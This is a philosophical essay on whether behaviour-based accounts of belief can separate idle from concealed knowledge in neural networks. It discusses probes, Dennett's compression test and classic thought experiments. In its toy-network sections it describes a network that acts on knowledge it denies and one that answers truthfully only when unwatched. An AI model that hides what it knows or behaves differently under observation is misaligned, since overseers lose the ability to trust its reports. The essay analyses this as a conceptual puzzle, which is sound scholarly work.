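# Knowledge that a machine encodes but does not express, and what it means for behaviour-based accounts of belief

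## Belief ascribed from behaviour, and two kinds of unexpressed knowledge

Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking something to be true. A belief need not be conscious, and at any given moment people aren't thinking about most of what they believe. Philosophers disagree about what it is to have a belief. Representationalists, the larger group according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief*, hold that a believer has a stored inner representation of the fact, ready for use in reasoning and planning. On behaviour-based accounts, believing something consists in what a person does or is ready to do, and the inner arrangement is incidental. The encyclopedia's example is Rudolfo, an alien who arrives by spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves just as a human in that position would. Nobody knows what is going on inside Rudolfo's head, yet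 it seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points.

Artificial neural networks reverse Rudolfo's situation. Engineers can record every number inside a network, and they sometimes find a fact there that its behaviour does not reveal. The fact may be idle information, which an observer can read from the network's internal states but which does not affect its behaviour. Or it may be concealed knowledge, which guides some of the network's behaviour while the network withholds or denies it. Someone who only questions the network may be unable to tell these apart, because the answers are equally unhelpful in both cases. Theories that tie belief to behaviour differ in whether they can distinguish the two and whether they classify them correctly.

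### Ryle's dispositions

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the best-known early version of the view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). For Ryle, to believe something is to have a disposition, which is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. Glass, for example, is brittle even if nobody strikes it. In Ryle's example of belief, someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin says so without hesitation, objects when others deny it, draws conclusions from it, skates warily, shudders, and imagines accidents. The believer doesn't have to do any particular one of these things. Ryle called the exercises of such dispositions "indefinitely heterogeneous", in a passage quoted in the blog essay *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012). He thought epistemologists go wrong when they expect a single kind of intellectual process behind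 the verbs "know" and "believe".

Roderick Chisholm raised the standard objection to defining belief by behaviour in 1957. A woman who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off water and wants to stay dry. If her other attitudes were different, the same belief would lead to different behaviour. A behavioural definition of the belief must therefore either be wrong about some people or include further beliefs and desires, which the definition was meant to explain.

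### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett accepted this interdependence and built a method on it. His example, recounted in *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018), is a chess computer whose behaviour an observer can predict in three ways. From the physical stance, the observer applies the laws of nature to the machine's parts. From the design stance, the observer ignores the parts and assumes that the program works as its designers intended. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the machine as a rational opponent that knows the rules and wants to win, works out the best move, and predicts that the machine will play it.

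*Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes Dennett at length on how to apply the intentional stance. The observer assumes that the system is rational, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. The observer starts by crediting the system with every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available, then revises when predictions fail. Dennett openly acknowledged that ascribing beliefs and desires together in this way is circular.

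Interpretationism turns this method of prediction into a claim about what belief is. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, adopt Goldstein and Lederman's (2025) formula that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, trace the view to Dennett, Donald Davidson and the computer scientist John McCarthy.

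Dennett's view differs from crude behaviourism, which defines each belief by its own list of movements and has no use for inner states. He ascribed beliefs in whole sets, so that no single belief has a behaviour of its own, and he allowed for inner representations. He objected only to starting from them. Once the intentional strategy works on an object, investigators try to interpret its internal states as representations, and a state can count as one only through its role in regulating the object's behaviour. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) also rejects the reading on which beliefs have no causal power. A sign reading "Free Lunch" draws more people in New York than in Tokyo, and the beliefs it produces explain the difference better than its colour or lettering does.

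The formula is permissive. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some versions might imply that thermometers have beliefs. It separates pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable as a believer is enough, from supplemented versions that add background conditions. Dennett required that treating the thing as a believer explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. Beim Graben describes a stranger case, in which nickel microspheres floating on water in an alternating magnetic field assemble themselves into snakes that swim about and swallow stray spheres. Observers find it hard not to call the snakes hungry, although ordinary physics explains everything they do. Applying Dennett's condition to such cases requires some measure of "better".

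### The test of *Real Patterns*

Dennett's measure comes from data compression. He printed six pictures, which he called frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program made five black bars in each frame by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, and random noise then changed some of the dots. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than this verbatim list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. For the frames, the shorter description would be the rule for the bars followed by the exceptions.

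How much the rule saves depends on the noise. If each dot is wrong with probability r, the cheapest way of recording which dots are wrong takes on average about 900 × H(r) bits, where

H(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r)

is the entropy of one dot, that is, the uncertainty in bits about whether that dot is an exception. The frames as Bedau and Humphreys present them, in their collection of readings, have the following noise rates, from which the costs follow.

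| Frame | Noise rate | Expected exceptions | Bits to record them | Saving on 900 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 823 | 77 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

Stating the rule also takes bits, perhaps a few dozen. For frame F, the total is therefore slightly longer than the verbatim list, as Dennett observed, so no pattern remains even though the same program made the frame. These figures also assume an efficient code. Naming one dot among 900 takes almost 10 bits, so a plain list of the 225 exceptions in frame A would take about 2,200 bits, and the bars would not count as a pattern, though anyone can see them. They do count because the definition requires only that an efficient description exist.

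An observer may not care about the exceptions. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of Dennett's essays, points out that noise can be described very briefly when the aim is to reproduce a signal's statistics rather than the signal itself. Dennett allowed for this. For some purposes one need only send "bars with 25% noise", and a gambler who bets on the next dot by the rule for the bars, and plans for the errors, will still get rich.

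On this view, belief is the same sort of pattern, found in what people do. One can easily predict that someone will duck a thrown brick by ascribing to them a belief about the brick. It would be hopeless to try to predict this by following the photons to the eye and the chemistry along the nerves. Dennett's most extreme example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. One could build a chess-playing computer inside the grid from something like ten trillion cells. An observer who recognises that it is playing chess can guess its next move in moments, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

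Jerry Fodor, the leading representationalist of the time, held that such a pattern could be real only if a cleaner version of it existed as structures in the brain. Dennett thought such structures might exist but need not, because many small causes can add up to an orderly result without any inner copy of it. A bird's wing, for example, conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. Many readers find it harder to accept Dennett's further claim that two interpreters can ascribe different beliefs to the same woman with no deeper fact to settle which of them has described her real beliefs. The two might predict her behaviour about equally well over the years, disagree about one momentous decision, and each attribute their failed predictions to noise.

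Smolin and Wilder ran a test close to this one on language models. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked sixteen questions, three calling for a probability judgement and thirteen for a decision. They assumed that all sixteen responses depended on a single number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. They inferred that number from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

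This is good evidence that belief is a useful compression of what strong models do, but it has two limits that matter for unexpressed knowledge. Smolin and Wilder infer the number entirely from outputs, so information that never reaches an output cannot affect it. They also fix its scale by assuming that the probability a model states equals, on average, the probability it believes. That is reasonable for a model that answers candidly, but it would fail for one that acts on a fact and declines to report it.

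### Weights, activations and probes

Looking for such facts directly requires examining the network's internal workings. A neural network is made of many simple units. Each unit takes numbers from earlier units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers that the units pass on are called activations, and they change with the input. A language model's final output is a probability for each possible next piece of text. A program draws one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

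A probe is a small, separate classifier that researchers train to read some property from these activations. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give a simple example. Researchers run the sentence "China is bigger than the Vatican" through a model, record the activations at one layer, and label them true. They label the activations for "Russia is smaller than Hungary" false. After training the probe on many such pairs, they test it on new sentences. The probe receives only the activations, so if it sorts the new sentences correctly, something in the activations varies with truth, or at least with some property that correlated with truth in the examples.

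A successful probe shows that a network encodes information, but not that the network uses it. Philosophers who look for beliefs inside networks therefore also require the internal state to affect later processing or output. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) likewise treats internal representations and dispositions to act as separate questions. Friedman and Duede would give priority to behaviour. People sometimes accept a claim, treating it as good enough to act on, without believing it. Acceptance shifts with the practical stakes, whereas belief responds to evidence. They argue that only behaviour across many situations can distinguish the two, and that present probes are much too coarse to do so.

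### A toy network

A very small network makes the problem exact. Let p be the statement that the ice ahead is thin. A hidden unit h, lying between the inputs and the outputs, has activation +1 when p is true and −1 when p is false. There are two outputs. One answers the question "is p true?" with "yes", "no" or "don't know", and the other chooses between going round the ice and crossing it. For each output the network computes a score for every option and takes the highest:

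- "yes" scores a × h, "no" scores −a × h, and "don't know" scores 1 + m × w
- going round scores c × h, and crossing scores 0.5

Here a and c are the weights on the two connections leading out of h. The input w is 1 when the network is being watched and 0 otherwise, and m is the weight on that input. Three settings of the weights give three versions.

| Version | a | c | m | Answer | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
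| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | always "don't know" | always crosses |
| Concealed | 0 | 2 | 0 | always "don't know" | goes round when p is true, crosses when p is false |
| Masked | 2 | 0 | 10 | correct when unwatched, "don't know" when watched | always crosses |

The third version takes its name from the philosophy of dispositions, where a mask stops a disposition from showing without removing it. A probe on h correctly reads off whether p is true every time in all three versions, so its accuracy cannot distinguish them. When the ice is thin, in which versions does the network know that it is? "Know" can simply mean "believe correctly" here, since the other conditions philosophers place on knowledge make no difference to the example.

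Hardly anyone thinks that readable information is enough. If it were, the answer would be all three. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, even a representationalist requires a representation to be available for inference and planning, and in the idle version h is available for neither. Ryle would agree that the idle network does not know, because nothing it would do under any input depends on p. An interpretationist also concludes this, although Dennett's starting rule favours ascribing the belief, since the network has been exposed to the fact and thin ice is presumably relevant to its interests. But the network crosses thin ice as readily as thick. "Always crosses, always says 'don't know'" describes its conduct completely, so adding a belief about the ice would make the description longer without helping to predict anything more.

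One objection to this verdict is that if a is changed from 0 to 2, the idle network begins to answer correctly without being shown any more ice. It had nothing left to learn, so perhaps it knew already. The reply is that the change made a new network with new dispositions. Similarly, a thermometer sealed inside a wall registers the temperature, but the heating system has no information about how cold the house is until someone connects the two. This reply seems the better view of the toy network, where h has no route to any output. It is less obviously right for a large network, where a slightly different question might open a route that the usual questions leave closed.

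In the concealed version the arithmetic of the frames applies directly. Suppose the network meets 900 stretches of ice, half of them thin, in random order. Its record of going round and crossing then looks like 900 coin tosses and takes 900 bits to send on its own. If the receiver already has a list of where the ice was thin, the sender need only say that the network acts as though it knows. If the network acted otherwise on 1% of occasions, specifying the exceptions would take 73 bits, and at 25% it would take 730. Ascribing the knowledge therefore shortens the message until the exceptions reach half. An interpretationist should conclude that the concealed network knows p, and must then explain its answers. Perhaps it wants to hide what it knows, or perhaps its answering machinery has no connection to what guides its steps. In so small a network both explanations predict the same behaviour.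 On Ryle's account the case is mixed, because the network acts warily but isn't ready to say that the ice is thin. No item on Ryle's list of dispositions is compulsory, so the list gives no rule for weighing one against the other.

Defenders of dispositional accounts usually account for silent believers by saying that they would assent if they were willing to reveal their true opinion. The encyclopedia's example is a Muscovite in 1937 who privately thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and would say so if the political climate changed. The masked network is similar, since it answers correctly when unwatched, but the concealed network is not, because no change in circumstances would make it answer while a is zero.

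Suppose that someone is always watching the masked network. It says "don't know" every time and crosses every stretch of ice, so its record matches the idle network's exactly. Ryle's definition still separates the two, because a system can have a disposition even if the conditions that would trigger it never occur. The interpretationist formula refers only to a system's actions. If those are the actions the system actually performs, neither network knows anything about the ice. If they include what it would have done with nobody watching, the masked network knows about the ice and the idle one does not, and the two differ only in behaviour that never took place.

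## Imagined believers who show nothing, 1963 to 1994

Two systems can behave identically for as long as they exist even though only one of them knows a particular fact. Philosophers encountered this problem decades before anyone could record the activity inside a neural network. They imagined creatures whose behaviour does not reveal their mental states, and the best known of these feel pain without showing it.

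### Spartans who hide their pain

In *Brains and Behavior*, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1965) invented believers who show nothing. He meant them to refute logical behaviourism, the doctrine that all talk about mental events translates into talk about actual or potential behaviour. (He had read the paper aloud in 1961, and philosophers often date it to 1963.) Putnam said that nobody still held the doctrine in that form, but that many philosophers accepted a weaker one, in which the meaning of "pain" guarantees that people in pain normally wince, groan or complain.

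Putnam compared pain with polio, which doctors first recognised by its symptoms. When they discovered the virus, they concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. He took this to show that "polio" had always meant whatever normally causes the symptoms, and a cause is not made up of its effects. He thought pain was likewise the normal cause of wincing and groaning, and could occur without them in other circumstances.

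Putnam's super-spartans are adults who have trained themselves, for ideological reasons, to suppress every wince, scream and bead of sweat. They dislike pain as much as anyone and will admit to it, but in a pleasant, even voice. A behaviourist might answer that their children still cry, and that this is enough to tie the word "pain" to behaviour. Putnam therefore supposes that, after millions of years, their children are born already speaking the language and sharing the ideology. Finally, he imagines super-super-spartans, who do not admit to pain and pretend not to know what it is. One of them may be thinking that in another minute he will scream and disgrace his family, yet show no sign of it.

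The argument then runs as follows.

1. If logical behaviourism is true even in its weak form, "X is in pain" entails something about how X would at least normally or probably behave.
2. Super-super-spartans are in pain, and no such statement is true of them.
3. The story about them contains no contradiction.
4. So logical behaviourism is false even in its weak form.

Behaviourists typically attacked the third premise by arguing that nobody could tell a super-super-spartan from someone who really had no idea what pain was, so the story was untestable and only seemed to make sense. Putnam replied that the two are indistinguishable only by overt behaviour, and that their brains could still provide evidence. He imagined scientists discovering a new kind of wave from human brains, which a simple scheme decoded into coherent English that matched what people were silently thinking. If the same scheme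 worked on the super-super-spartans, he argued, chance could not explain it. Physicists similarly infer from lines in sunlight that the sun contains cadmium, although nobody has heated cadmium there. Putnam allowed that further evidence could overturn the inference about the super-super-spartans. For example, a second kind of wave might decode into thoughts about having fooled the visitors with the first.

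### What changes when the case is about belief

Putnam's story of the super-super-spartans is somewhat less persuasive if they hide a belief instead of a pain. Pain has a distinctive feeling, and Putnam held that nobody can have a severe pain without knowing it, so readers have a definite inner fact to imagine. Belief has no comparable feeling. Coming to believe something may bring relief or smugness, but most beliefs go unnoticed for years, and people can be wrong about which ones they have.

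Belief is also harder to hide than pain, because a belief can bear on almost any action, whereas only a few dozen responses express pain. Someone who hid the belief that the ice is thin as completely as the super-super-spartans hide pain would have to walk onto the ice. Most people who keep a secret only guard what they say, and they go on using what they know.

The story does less damage to interpretationism than to logical behaviourism for a more general reason, which is that beliefs and desires explain the super-super-spartans' silence. They believe that groaning would disgrace their families, and they want to avoid the disgrace. The umbrella objection, which Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) credits to Chisholm's *Perceiving* (1957) and to the British philosopher Peter Geach, also implies that different combinations of beliefs and desires can produce the same behaviour.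 A man who denies knowing where the money is may be telling the truth, or he may know and want to keep the money.

Interpretationists ascribe beliefs and desires together, so they can explain concealment as they would any other behaviour. They would predict it of someone who holds a belief and wants to hide it.

Trying to hide knowledge can leave strong evidence of it. Suppose ten rooms have three lockers each, and someone has put a cashbox in one locker in each room, chosen at random. An interrogator asks a suspect to guess the locker in each room. A suspect who knows nothing misses all ten with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. A suspect who knows and always points to a wrong locker is certain to miss all ten. Ten misses are therefore about 58 times as likely from that suspect as from an ignorant one. A cleverer suspect would point to the right locker about a third of the time, and the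 answers would then fit knowledge and ignorance equally well. The interrogator would have to watch what the suspect did afterwards, since going straight to the right lockers at night would show that the suspect knew where the money was.

The method needs a limit, because any ascription of belief can be defended by adding a wish to hide it. One could say that a neighbour believes the earth is flat and has resolved never to show it. Under Dennett's measure from *Real Patterns*, the added belief and desire must shorten the description of a person's behaviour by more than the length needed to state them, by predicting things that ignorance would not. The suspect's visit to the lockers passes this test, but the neighbour's silence fails because someone without the belief would be silent too.

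Super-super-spartans of belief would also fail the test, as long as their discipline never slipped. Putnam imagines converting one ordinary super-spartan, who starts to wince and reports that his pains are no worse than before. Putnam finds it absurd that we should be entitled to ascribe pain to the whole species only if this one man existed. An interpretationist can agree if they also count what the others would do if converted.

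### Dennett on reading beliefs from brains

In his example of the decodable waves, Putnam assumed that a brain can settle what behaviour leaves open. Dennett doubted this in his 1975 essay *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, reprinted in *Brainstorms*. His example is Sam, a reputable art critic who praises, buys and promotes his own son's mediocre paintings. Sam may know that the paintings are poor and do this out of loyalty, or love may have blinded him so that he thinks they are good. His behaviour would be the same either way, because even if he knew, he would deny it to his grave.

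Most people feel that one of the two must be true and that a neuroscientist might find out which. The neuroscientist would match Sam's openly held beliefs to states of his brain, work out the code from these pairs, and use it to read the beliefs he keeps to himself. Researchers follow roughly the same plan when they train a probe on labelled sentences and then apply it to new ones. Dennett found the idea tempting but suspected that it was incoherent. He could not prove this, and offered a series of difficulties instead.

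Dennett argues that finding text in the brain would not be enough until someone showed how the text connects to the causes of bodily action. He gives a real example from neuroscience. Signals in a locust's nervous system carry accurate information about the position of its wings, but when experimenters replaced these signals with random ones, the insect flew as well as before. The locust apparently makes no use of this information, even though scientists can decode it.

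Another difficulty is that a person cannot hold a belief in isolation. Suppose the neuroscientist tries to rewire Tom to believe that he has an older brother in Cleveland. A friend in a bar asks whether Tom has any brothers or sisters, and he mentions the brother. When the friend asks for the brother's name, Tom may be astonished at what he has just said, or he may insist that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. In neither case has he acquired the belief. To give it to him, the neuroscientist would also have to give him many other beliefs that cohere with it.

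The brain also cannot store every belief separately. Dennett believed that New York is not on the moon, that salt is not green, and indefinitely many other things of this sort, which are too many for a brain to store. Some mechanism must work out most of them on demand from a smaller store. If that mechanism had to look up stored instructions for drawing conclusions, it would need another mechanism to read and apply them, and so on without end. Some of a person's knowledge must therefore lie in how the brain works.

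Even reading Sam's brain successfully might not show what he believed. The neuroscientist might find that Sam's last thought was that at least he had fathered a great artist. But people deceive themselves, and a person's sincere judgement can misrepresent what they believe. Dennett concluded that if rival translations of a brain state fit behaviour equally well, the state's content is indeterminate, and perhaps there is no difference between the two Sams to discover.

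The demand for a reader and the case of Tom are persuasive, and any theory of belief could accept them. The conclusion about Sam is less secure, because two men with the same life story may still differ in what they would have done in other circumstances. If a broker offered Sam, in complete secrecy, insurance against a fall in the price of his son's paintings, a Sam who knows that they are poor would have a reason to buy it that a blinded Sam would lack. The fact that no broker may ever make the offer seems a poor reason to say that there is no fact about what Sam believes. A brain scan that could show how Sam would have answered the broker would be evidence about his belief even on a behaviour-based account.

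### Stich's states below belief

Much of the information in a human head has more effect than the locust's signals, which do nothing, but less than Sam's secret, which, if he has one, shapes his whole conduct. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stephen Stich (1978) called such information subdoxastic, meaning "below belief". A subdoxastic state helps to cause beliefs but is not itself a belief.

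His main example is grammar. Given a few samples, people with no training can sort new sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical very consistently, but they cannot say how they do it. Presumably something in them stores information about the rules of their language. Another example comes from Béla Julesz's experiments on vision, in which each eye saw the same random pattern of black and white dots, except that one section was shifted sideways in one of the two copies. Viewers saw that section float in front of or behind the rest. Some mechanism in them must measure the mismatch between the two images, but they can report only the depth.

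Stich argues that these states lack two marks of ordinary belief. People can usually report what they believe, or at least become aware of it, when someone asks. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can lead to almost any other when combined with suitable further beliefs. Suppose that a speaker's language system stores a grammatical rule r, and that she comes to believe that if r is a rule of English, the linguist Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. She will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, whereas a linguist who believed r in the ordinary way would do so at once. The stored rule helps her speak and judge sentences, but it is cut off from the rest of her thinking.

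Gilbert Harman, another American philosopher, had argued the opposite. He held that retinal stimulations are beliefs, because perception involves inference all the way down to the stimulation of the retina and only beliefs can serve as premises. Stich accepts that the inference may go all the way down but denies that its premises must be beliefs. He argues that however one uses "belief", the states that combine freely still differ from those that do not, and a psychologist needs some way to mark the difference.

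A later essay with the same title, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, separates the two marks with an imagined person who is disposed to judge that a principle of syntax is true but draws no inferences from it. It is hard to say whether that person believes the principle. For a neural network, the inferential mark is more useful, because an experimenter can test whether a piece of information combines with others without first settling whether anything in the network is conscious.

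An interpretationist has a reason not to credit a speaker with belief in the rules of her grammar, even though she obeys them in nearly every sentence and the ascription would predict much of what she says. A rational agent who believed the rules would also use them outside conversation, for example to draw the conclusion about Chomsky. The speaker does not, so the ascription fails outside one narrow area. If information that she uses in every sentence can fall short of belief because it is cut off from everything else, then idle information, which she never uses at all, has a much weaker claim.

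As an exception, Stich was inclined to classify a state as a belief if a psychological mechanism were actively blocking access to it, as psychoanalysts suppose happens with unconscious beliefs. If the block were removed, the person could become aware of the belief, whereas a stored rule of grammar has no ordinary route to awareness that could be blocked.

Stich also discussed experiments by Eckhard Hess in which men preferred one of two nearly identical portraits without noticing that its subject had larger pupils. Some might have noticed if Hess had asked them about the pupils. Stich thought the question would then have created a belief instead of revealing one they already had. Likewise, if someone extracts a fact from a network by skilful questioning, the network may not have believed it beforehand.

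### Strawson's Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the British philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the reverse of Stich's states, which do little inside the head but still affect behaviour. His Weather Watchers are intelligent creatures rooted to the ground on a distant planet, who take a deep interest in the weather. They see clouds gather, expect rain and hope for sun. They can't move, speak or make any other sign, and they have no tendency even to try, because their bodies lack the necessary parts.

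Strawson has to claim only that such creatures are possible. If believing something were just being disposed to behave in certain ways, a creature with no dispositions to behave could not believe anything. A Weather Watcher that expects rain would be a counterexample. Unlike the super-super-spartans, it is not suppressing any behaviour, and no change in its opinions or its society would make it act.

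A Weather Watcher does not have the capacity to report rain just because it would do so if someone connected its brain to a loudspeaker. Block gives the reason in a note on capacities. In some possible world surgeons have given Jimmy Carter a womb, but that does not give the actual Carter the capacity to bear children. What a creature could do after a rebuild is a fact about a different creature. The same was true of the toy network when someone changed one of its weights.

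A better reply allows some of the relevant dispositions to be inward. Ryle's list for the man who believes that the ice is thin includes imagining accidents and drawing conclusions, and a Weather Watcher can do both. It can also feel surprise when the sky clears, or infer from dark clouds that it is about to be disappointed. A creature with these dispositions still counts as a believer, even though an outside observer would see no sign of them.

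An interpretationist who counts only actions has to say that Weather Watchers believe nothing, or that the story has no definite content. The second answer has some merit, because an observer who found one of the creatures would have to decide that a certain state meant "rain is coming" with no action to check it against. The state's causes would help a little, but a barometer also responds to the causes of rain. The story is convincing because Strawson tells the reader what the creatures are thinking. He also assumes in the same book that the main candidates for mental phenomena are "in the head". An interpretationist can grant that beliefs have inner causes and still deny that what is in the head is enough to determine which beliefs they are. So the Weather Watchers do not refute interpretationism by themselves, but they do show that it has a counterintuitive consequence, since most readers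 find the creatures easy to imagine.

### Block's machine

Block attacked a different behaviourist claim, that intelligent behaviour is sufficient for intelligence, by which he meant the possession of thought or reason. He agreed that perfect actors refute behaviourist accounts of pain and belief, but noticed that they do not refute this claim. A clever being can pretend to be stupid, so intelligent behaviour is not necessary for intelligence. But it might still be sufficient, because it is hard to see how something that cannot think could pretend perfectly that it can.

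Block described a machine that converses sensibly without being intelligent. Anyone typing for an hour can produce only a finite number of different strings of sentences. In his example, a huge team of programmers lists every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would, and records the list on tape. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the second sentence from that one. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It has a sensible answer to everything, but Block judged that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

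If Block is right, two systems could match in everything they do and would do, and yet only one of them would think. Intelligence would then depend partly on internal processing, but Block did not require that processing to resemble a human's. He would call Martians with quite different mental machinery intelligent. He claimed only that one sort of processing, looking up prepared replies, rules intelligence out.

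One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block works through an estimate that assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and a hundred such sentences in an hour's conversation. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He also describes a smaller version, in which the programmers store only one reply to each thing the interrogator might type. With fifty sentences from the interrogator, this still leaves about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. Block answers that a claim about what intelligence is must hold in every possible case, including those that the laws of physics rule out.

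Dennett, replying to an early version of the argument at a conference in 1978, proposed amending the definition of intelligence to the capacity to respond sensibly by means that avoid this explosion in the number of cases to search. Block replied that this is a condition on internal processing, so anyone who adopts it has conceded his main point. He added that some version of his machine might meet the condition if it only requires a system to put off the explosion for long enough, while human beings might fail it if it requires a system to avoid the explosion altogether.

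The machine is a problem for interpretationism as well as for the older view. Treating it as Aunt Bertha, with her memories and her opinions about silly questions, would predict its replies far more briefly than the tape does, so by the interpretationist formula it has her beliefs. An interpretationist can accept this or add a requirement about how the behaviour is produced, and adding the requirement seems better. The machine is less of a problem in practice. A network with a trillion weights could store only a tiny fraction of 10⁷⁵⁰ replies, so it must produce most of its conversation in some more compact way, even if it answers some familiar questions from memory.

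### Idle, concealed or neither

These cases press on behaviour-based accounts at different points.

| Case | What is inside | What shows | Kind of threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-super-spartans, with a belief in place of the pain | A belief and a strong wish to hide it | Nothing, while the discipline lasts | Concealment |
| Sam, if he knows the paintings are poor | A belief and a loving reason to hide it | Praise that a sincere admirer would also give | Concealment |
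| The locust's wing signals | Accurate information that nothing uses | Nothing | Idleness |
| Weather Watchers | Beliefs that lead to other thoughts and feelings | Nothing, in any circumstances | Idleness |
| Stich's rules of grammar | Information with one narrow use | Fluent speech | Neither in full, but close to idleness |
| Block's machine | Recorded replies | Everything a thinker would show | Neither |

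Concealment is a problem for an interpretationist only when it is complete. If a secret belief guides some of what a person does, the belief and the wish to hide it together explain that behaviour. Sam and the super-super-spartans show no such behaviour, so an interpretationist can attribute a hidden state to them only if behaviour that never occurs also counts.

The locust's idle information poses no problem, because hardly anyone is tempted to say that the insect believes something about its wings. The problem arises with the Weather Watchers, whose information has many effects inside them but never affects their behaviour. The grammar rules show that one part of a system can use a piece of information heavily while the rest has no access to it, so whether the information counts as idle may depend on which of the system's activities an observer examines.

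## Counting what a system would do as well as what it does

If somebody is always watching, the masked network and the idle network differ only in what they would do if left alone. A behaviour-based account can distinguish them by counting possible behaviour as well as actual behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* notes that dispositionalists and interpretationists both do this, since both ask how a system would act in a range of circumstances. They then have to say which circumstances to include.

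### Stalnaker's formula

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave an influential version of the view in 1984. On his account, someone believes that P if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires, whatever those may be, in a world where P and all their other beliefs were true. They want P if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about in a world where their beliefs were true.

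The account defines belief and desire in terms of each other, so an observer has to ascribe them together, as in Dennett's method. Chisholm's objection about the umbrella therefore loses its force.

Suppose the toy network wants to stay dry. When the ice is thin, the concealed version goes round it. That is how to stay dry if the ice is thin, so by this formula the network believes the ice is thin. Its "don't know" is no evidence against this if it also wants to keep the fact to itself. The idle version crosses, which makes sense only if the ice will hold. If the formula gives it any belief about the ice, it is the false belief that the ice is safe, even though h correctly registers that the ice is thin.

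The masked network also crosses thin ice, so it can count as believing that the ice is thin only if it doesn't mind getting wet but wants to answer truthfully when alone. Stalnaker's formula allows this, because the desires can be anything. The case depends on the masked network having a disposition to answer that it never shows while someone is watching. The formula takes the notion of a disposition for granted, but that notion is harder to define than it looks.

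### Masks and finks

The obvious definition of a disposition is a conditional. An object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about. Ryle and many others accepted this definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects the counterexamples that have since persuaded most philosophers to abandon or complicate it.

Mark Johnston described one kind in 1992. Someone packs a fragile glass for the post. If a hammer struck the parcel, the glass would survive, yet it is just as fragile as before. The packing is a mask, which blocks the process by which a blow would break the glass but doesn't change the glass itself.

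C. B. Martin's 1994 examples involve finks, which change a disposition itself, whereas a mask only stops it from showing. An electrical wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin connects a dead wire to a device he calls an electro-fink, which senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and instantly makes it live. The wire would conduct if touched, but until then it is dead. The device can also run in reverse, making a live wire dead whenever a conductor comes near.

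David Lewis added a third case, now known as a mimic. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam is within earshot. If anyone struck the dish, he would come and tear it apart. The dish would therefore break if struck, even though it isn't fragile.

All three can occur when someone questions a mind or a machine. A wish to keep a secret can act as a mask. A question that contains its own answer produces a mimic, because the system can repeat the answer without having known it. Stich remarked of the portraits that asking men about pupil size might create a belief instead of revealing one, which would be something like an electro-fink.

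To deal with finks, Lewis proposed that an object has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if the condition came about and the object kept B for long enough, the condition and B would together cause the response. The dead wire fails this test because it conducts only after the device has changed it. The packed glass is still a problem, because it keeps its structure when the hammer strikes and doesn't break. Lewis preferred to handle masks by making the condition more specific, so that the glass is disposed to break when struck without packing.

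David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed instead that an object has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the specific cases where the condition holds. A glass is fragile because it would break in most of the cases where a hammer might strike it, even if it would survive in a few where it is packed in padding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there are infinitely many such cases and no obvious way to measure proportions of them. The proposal also has difficulty with secrets, because a good secret-keeper may stay silent in nearly every case.

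### Withholding as a mask

A man who knows where the money is would normally tell someone who asked. If he wants to keep the money, that desire stops him from saying what he believes, much as packing stops a fragile object from breaking when struck. If he loses interest in the money, he can answer without learning anything new. The masked network fits this description. When the ice is thin and someone is watching, "yes" scores 2 and "don't know" scores 11. When the watcher leaves, "don't know" drops to 1, so "yes" has the higher score.

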